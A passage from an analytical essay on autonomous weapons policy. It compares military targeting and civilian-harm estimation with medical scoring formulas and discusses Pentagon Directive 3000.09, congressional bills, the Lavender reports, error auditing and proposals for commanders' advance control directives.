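On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released a new version by early December.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update to the directive should widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. This software increasingly determines what the drones strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions, since people cannot agree on what they cover. The medical comparison supports CSIS, because anyone who wanted to know why Carmen lost her ventilator would examine the scoring rule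 rather than the machine.

Senators have drafted stricter rules. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the senior review into law, require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and set up a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, although the House Armed Services Committee included its own programme for reporting AI incidents. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October (Price, 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*).

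The Pentagon is moving faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for the military's drones should start operating by October 2027. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make that office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

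### Estimating and investigating civilian deaths

Before a planned attack, US analysts estimate the harm to civilians with a written method that resembles a triage protocol. A 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the method into five levels. Analysts first confirm the target and look for homes, schools and similar buildings nearby. If any are too close, they consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. They estimate casualties only at the last level, using a table of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision.

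Suppose the blast would reach 500 square metres of an apartment block, the table gives four people per 100 square metres at night, and the bomb would kill or badly injure a quarter of them. The estimate is 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5 casualties. If a wedding has brought 60 people into the same space, the true figure is 15. These numbers are invented, but the method does have this weakness because the table gives averages. It also leaves out people walking or driving past.

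An army could check the calibration of these estimates as researchers checked SOFA's, by comparing the total casualties predicted for hundreds of attacks with the actual total, but only if it knows how many casualties there were.

An investigation usually starts when a pilot, a relative or a journalist reports a possible civilian death. Officers check whether their forces attacked that place at that time, and then whether civilians probably died. A commander can then order a fuller inquiry, change procedures or offer the family money without admitting fault.

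Officers who rely on their own side's records can miss most of the civilian deaths. For *The Uncounted* (2017), journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five US-led coalition strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their work also shows that investigators who visit the sites can often identify the dead.

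### What is known about AI-suggested targets

The most detailed public account of AI-suggested targets is *Lavender* (+972 Magazine, 2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army had approved wide use of the system after checking several hundred of its choices and finding about 90% of them correct.

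The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. A log of how long analysts spent on each target could settle part of the dispute, but the military has not released one.

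If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking that a target is male would catch only the mistakes that involved women. And because the army checked only people the system had marked, the 90% figure does not show how many militants the system missed.

A careful review would have been feasible. At ten minutes each, 37,000 cases take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 25 analysts. At 20 seconds each, they take about 206 hours. Even Washington State's triage teams typically spent 102 seconds on each patient, about five times as long.

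Less is known about the American strikes on Iran in 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Early in the war the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its reportedly outdated data labelled as a military facility. The reports do not establish that AI chose the school. Better image recognition might not have prevented the strike, since a person using the same data could have made the same mistake.

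A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. This statement describes the procedure but not how well it works. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI might propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

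People approved the attacks in all these cases, at least formally, so none involved an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But the cases show how little an army may reveal about its errors even when people take part in the decisions.

### Could anyone count the mistakes?

The five conditions that made it possible to correct organ formulas are only partly met in war:

| Condition | Organ allocation | Autonomous weapons |
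|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | Centres send in patients' data | The weapon can record everything it detects, if the record survives |
| Known outcomes | Registries follow most patients | Nobody keeps a complete register of the dead |
| Public formula | Inputs published, sometimes weights too | Secret, partly for good reasons |
| Outside researchers | Doctors and statisticians with access to data | Journalists and monitoring groups, mostly without access |
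| Authority to amend | Yes, sometimes slow | Yes, and potentially fast |

Autonomous weapons could be easier to audit than soldiers, but only if they keep records. Soldiers remember firefights poorly and may have reasons to lie, whereas a weapon can store the image its sensors captured and the probability it calculated. However, a drone that explodes on its target destroys the stored data, and jamming may stop it from transmitting the data first. The Senate's record-keeping requirement would have to cover these weapons too.

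Outcomes are much harder to audit. An auditor needs to count the people the weapon wrongly attacked and the fighters it wrongly spared. To count the first group, someone has to reach the site and decide whether each dead person was a fighter. The only evidence for that may be the army's own intelligence, which may also have led the weapon to attack. An auditor who relies on it will find few errors, because any mistakes in the intelligence will also affect the audit. When the weapon wrongly spares a fighter, there is no body to examine, though he may reveal himself later by attacking.

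An army could measure both errors without killing anyone by copying the Boston hospitals, which scored patients without acting on the scores. It could run targeting software on drones that only watch, record whom the software would have attacked, and find out later who those people were. The army would still need reliable information about them, but they would be alive to be identified, and the test could also include people the software had ignored.

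The number of cases also matters. If testers check *n* attacks and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong person less than once in 1,000 attacks, they would need about 3,000 attacks without a mistake. Researchers tested SOFA on more than 200,000 patients, and the scoring method stayed the same throughout. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but these are spread across about 400 types, and a software update can make earlier test results out of date.

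### Can an army publish its formula?

Patients can do little to change their SOFA scores, but an enemy who knows a weapon's targeting formula will exploit it. If the weapon spares anyone with raised hands, fighters can approach it with their hands up. If it recognises rocket launchers by their shape and heat, they can disguise the launchers and put warm decoys elsewhere. The army therefore has good reason to keep the weapon's exact thresholds secret.

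That reason does not apply to everything. An army could publish how it tests its weapons, what kinds of targets they may attack, how many people they have killed and how many of those deaths were mistakes. Much of this would give the enemy little information beyond what it could learn from the attacks themselves.

Outsiders could also examine a secret formula without publishing it. Inspectors with security clearance could run a weapon's software on thousands of recorded scenes, much as researchers calculated British liver scores for real patients. They could then report the software's errors by age, sex and dress. They would need to be independent of the unit that bought the weapon and free to publish their totals.

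### Do tests hold once the enemy adapts?

SOFA did badly with COVID-19 patients even though nobody was trying to mislead it. In war, fighters will try to mislead the weapon. In the earlier example of the square, a weapon attacked 19 of 20 fighters and 49 of 980 civilians. If the fighters learn to hide from it half the time, it will attack 10 of them and still attack 49 civilians, so the share of its victims who are civilians will rise from 72% to 83%.

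An enemy might also want the weapon to kill civilians. In June 2026, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department was guarding against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether adversaries hoped to use such incidents to deprive the United States of access to allied territory (Gallego, 2026). A test that uses only decoys meant to protect a real tank would not cover such manipulation.

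Directive 3000.09 requires testing against realistic enemy countermeasures and retesting after software changes. But if the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, engineers may have to update the weapon before anyone has checked 3,000 cases. Untested software altered the British liver rankings in 2019 even without an enemy forcing rapid updates.

Tests should be most reliable where the enemy cannot easily change what the weapon looks for. A missile has to fly fast towards a ship to hit it, so it cannot pass for a fishing boat. But a man can put down his rifle, change his clothes or stand among civilians in a moment. This is a reason to treat weapons that intercept missiles differently from weapons that target people, as the directive's exceptions partly do.

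### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Medicine does not hold its formulas to Sparrow's standard that someone must be fairly to blame for each wrongful death. Some patients with blood type O probably died because of the faulty lung simulation. The people who built it made an honest mistake, the board relied on their results, and surgeons accepted the lungs they were offered. It is hard to find anyone who deserves punishment, yet few people would say transplant services must stop using formulas. During the pandemic, several states also protected doctors from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes.

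Sparrow's defenders can fairly reply that disease killed those patients, and that killing people requires clearer responsibility than failing to save them. But armies do not meet that higher standard with human soldiers either. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car in Kabul for hours before their commanders approved a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first defended the strike and admitted its mistake only after journalists had investigated. People had made every decision, yet the Pentagon punished nobody after an internal inquiry found errors but no violation of the law.

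So medicine, too, has deaths for which nobody is guilty. Somebody must still answer for them, by explaining what happened, compensating people where possible and changing the rule. Nobody at NHS Blood and Transplant had decided to alter patients' places on the liver list in 2019, but the organisation was responsible because it had chosen to run the software. An army that launches Sparrow's aircraft is likewise responsible for the attack on the surrendering soldiers, even though no officer ordered it.

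The responsibility gap is therefore a weak argument for banning every autonomous weapon, but a strong argument against letting an army use them if nobody can hold it accountable. Most armies would have trouble meeting that standard of accountability now. US law bars lawsuits over the military's combat activities in wartime, and a villager abroad cannot vote against the officials who approved the weapon. British liver patients had charities that could demand a review and researchers who could calculate their scores, but the people most at risk from a weapon usually have no comparable help in the country that uses it.

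The Pentagon's reply to NOTUS also puts responsibility on the operator, which is doubtful. An operator with 20 seconds and an outdated record did not cause the shortage of time or information. Punishing him would give the public someone to blame, but the next operator would still have only 20 seconds. The officer who set the pace is a better candidate for responsibility.

### Could a commander take responsibility in advance?

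Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" to accept responsibility before a weapon is launched. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients write down which treatments to refuse if they can no longer speak for themselves.

Devitt's proposal is for situations where a person cannot usefully supervise the weapon while it operates. Some weapons act too fast, some work in swarms too large for anyone to follow, and some, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, do almost nothing for weeks, so the supervisor's attention fades. Commanders would practise with the weapon in simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones. With experts' advice, they would then decide what it may and may not do while out of contact.

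A directive for a weapon guarding a valley might allow it to attack rocket launchers that have just fired, inside a marked area, between two and four in the morning. The directive might also require it to stop if it detected anyone on foot within 100 metres. Devitt wants directives to cover inaction too. If an unmanned vessel passes a stranded boat, someone should have decided beforehand whether it may reveal its position to help.

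Devitt argues that a commander's signature counts only if the commander is free to refuse, knows what is likely to happen and is capable of judging it. A commander who saw only selected facts, or who deferred to a machine's advice, has not really decided. These are good conditions, and a triage officer could use them too.

Devitt admits that the medical model, the advance care directive, has a poor record. Directives have helped some people, including patients with dementia, but there is much evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that a machine can be limited to a few functions and will not depart from what the commander authorised.

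That answer works only in part. If a patient's directive does not fit her situation, a doctor can notice and telephone her daughter. A weapon that never departs from its instructions will follow them even when they no longer make sense. Its instructions could tell it to hold fire in any situation the commander did not foresee, which is a sensible default for an attack. That default is less safe for a gun defending a ship, because an unfamiliar missile can still sink the ship.

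A patient who signs accepts a risk to her own body, but a commander who signs accepts a risk on behalf of people who were never asked. Devitt replies that commanders would risk guilt and prosecution. That risk may make them careful, but it is not the victims' consent. An advance control directive is therefore closer to a triage protocol, which some people also write for others. It would need the safeguards of the better protocols, such as public limits and someone outside the chain of command who can object.

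Devitt's own conditions could reopen the responsibility gap. After a disaster, a commander could argue that the briefing was incomplete, or that refusing to sign would have ended their career, and might be right. The directive would have to name the people who supplied the information and the superior who asked for the signature, so that responsibility passes to them.

Soldiers may also reuse a directive in situations it was not written for, as the doctors at Memorial Medical Center did with do-not-resuscitate orders. A commander's approval to use a weapon in an empty valley in March does not cover a town in June, so each directive should state where it applies and when it expires, and the weapon should be unable to fire outside that area or after that date.
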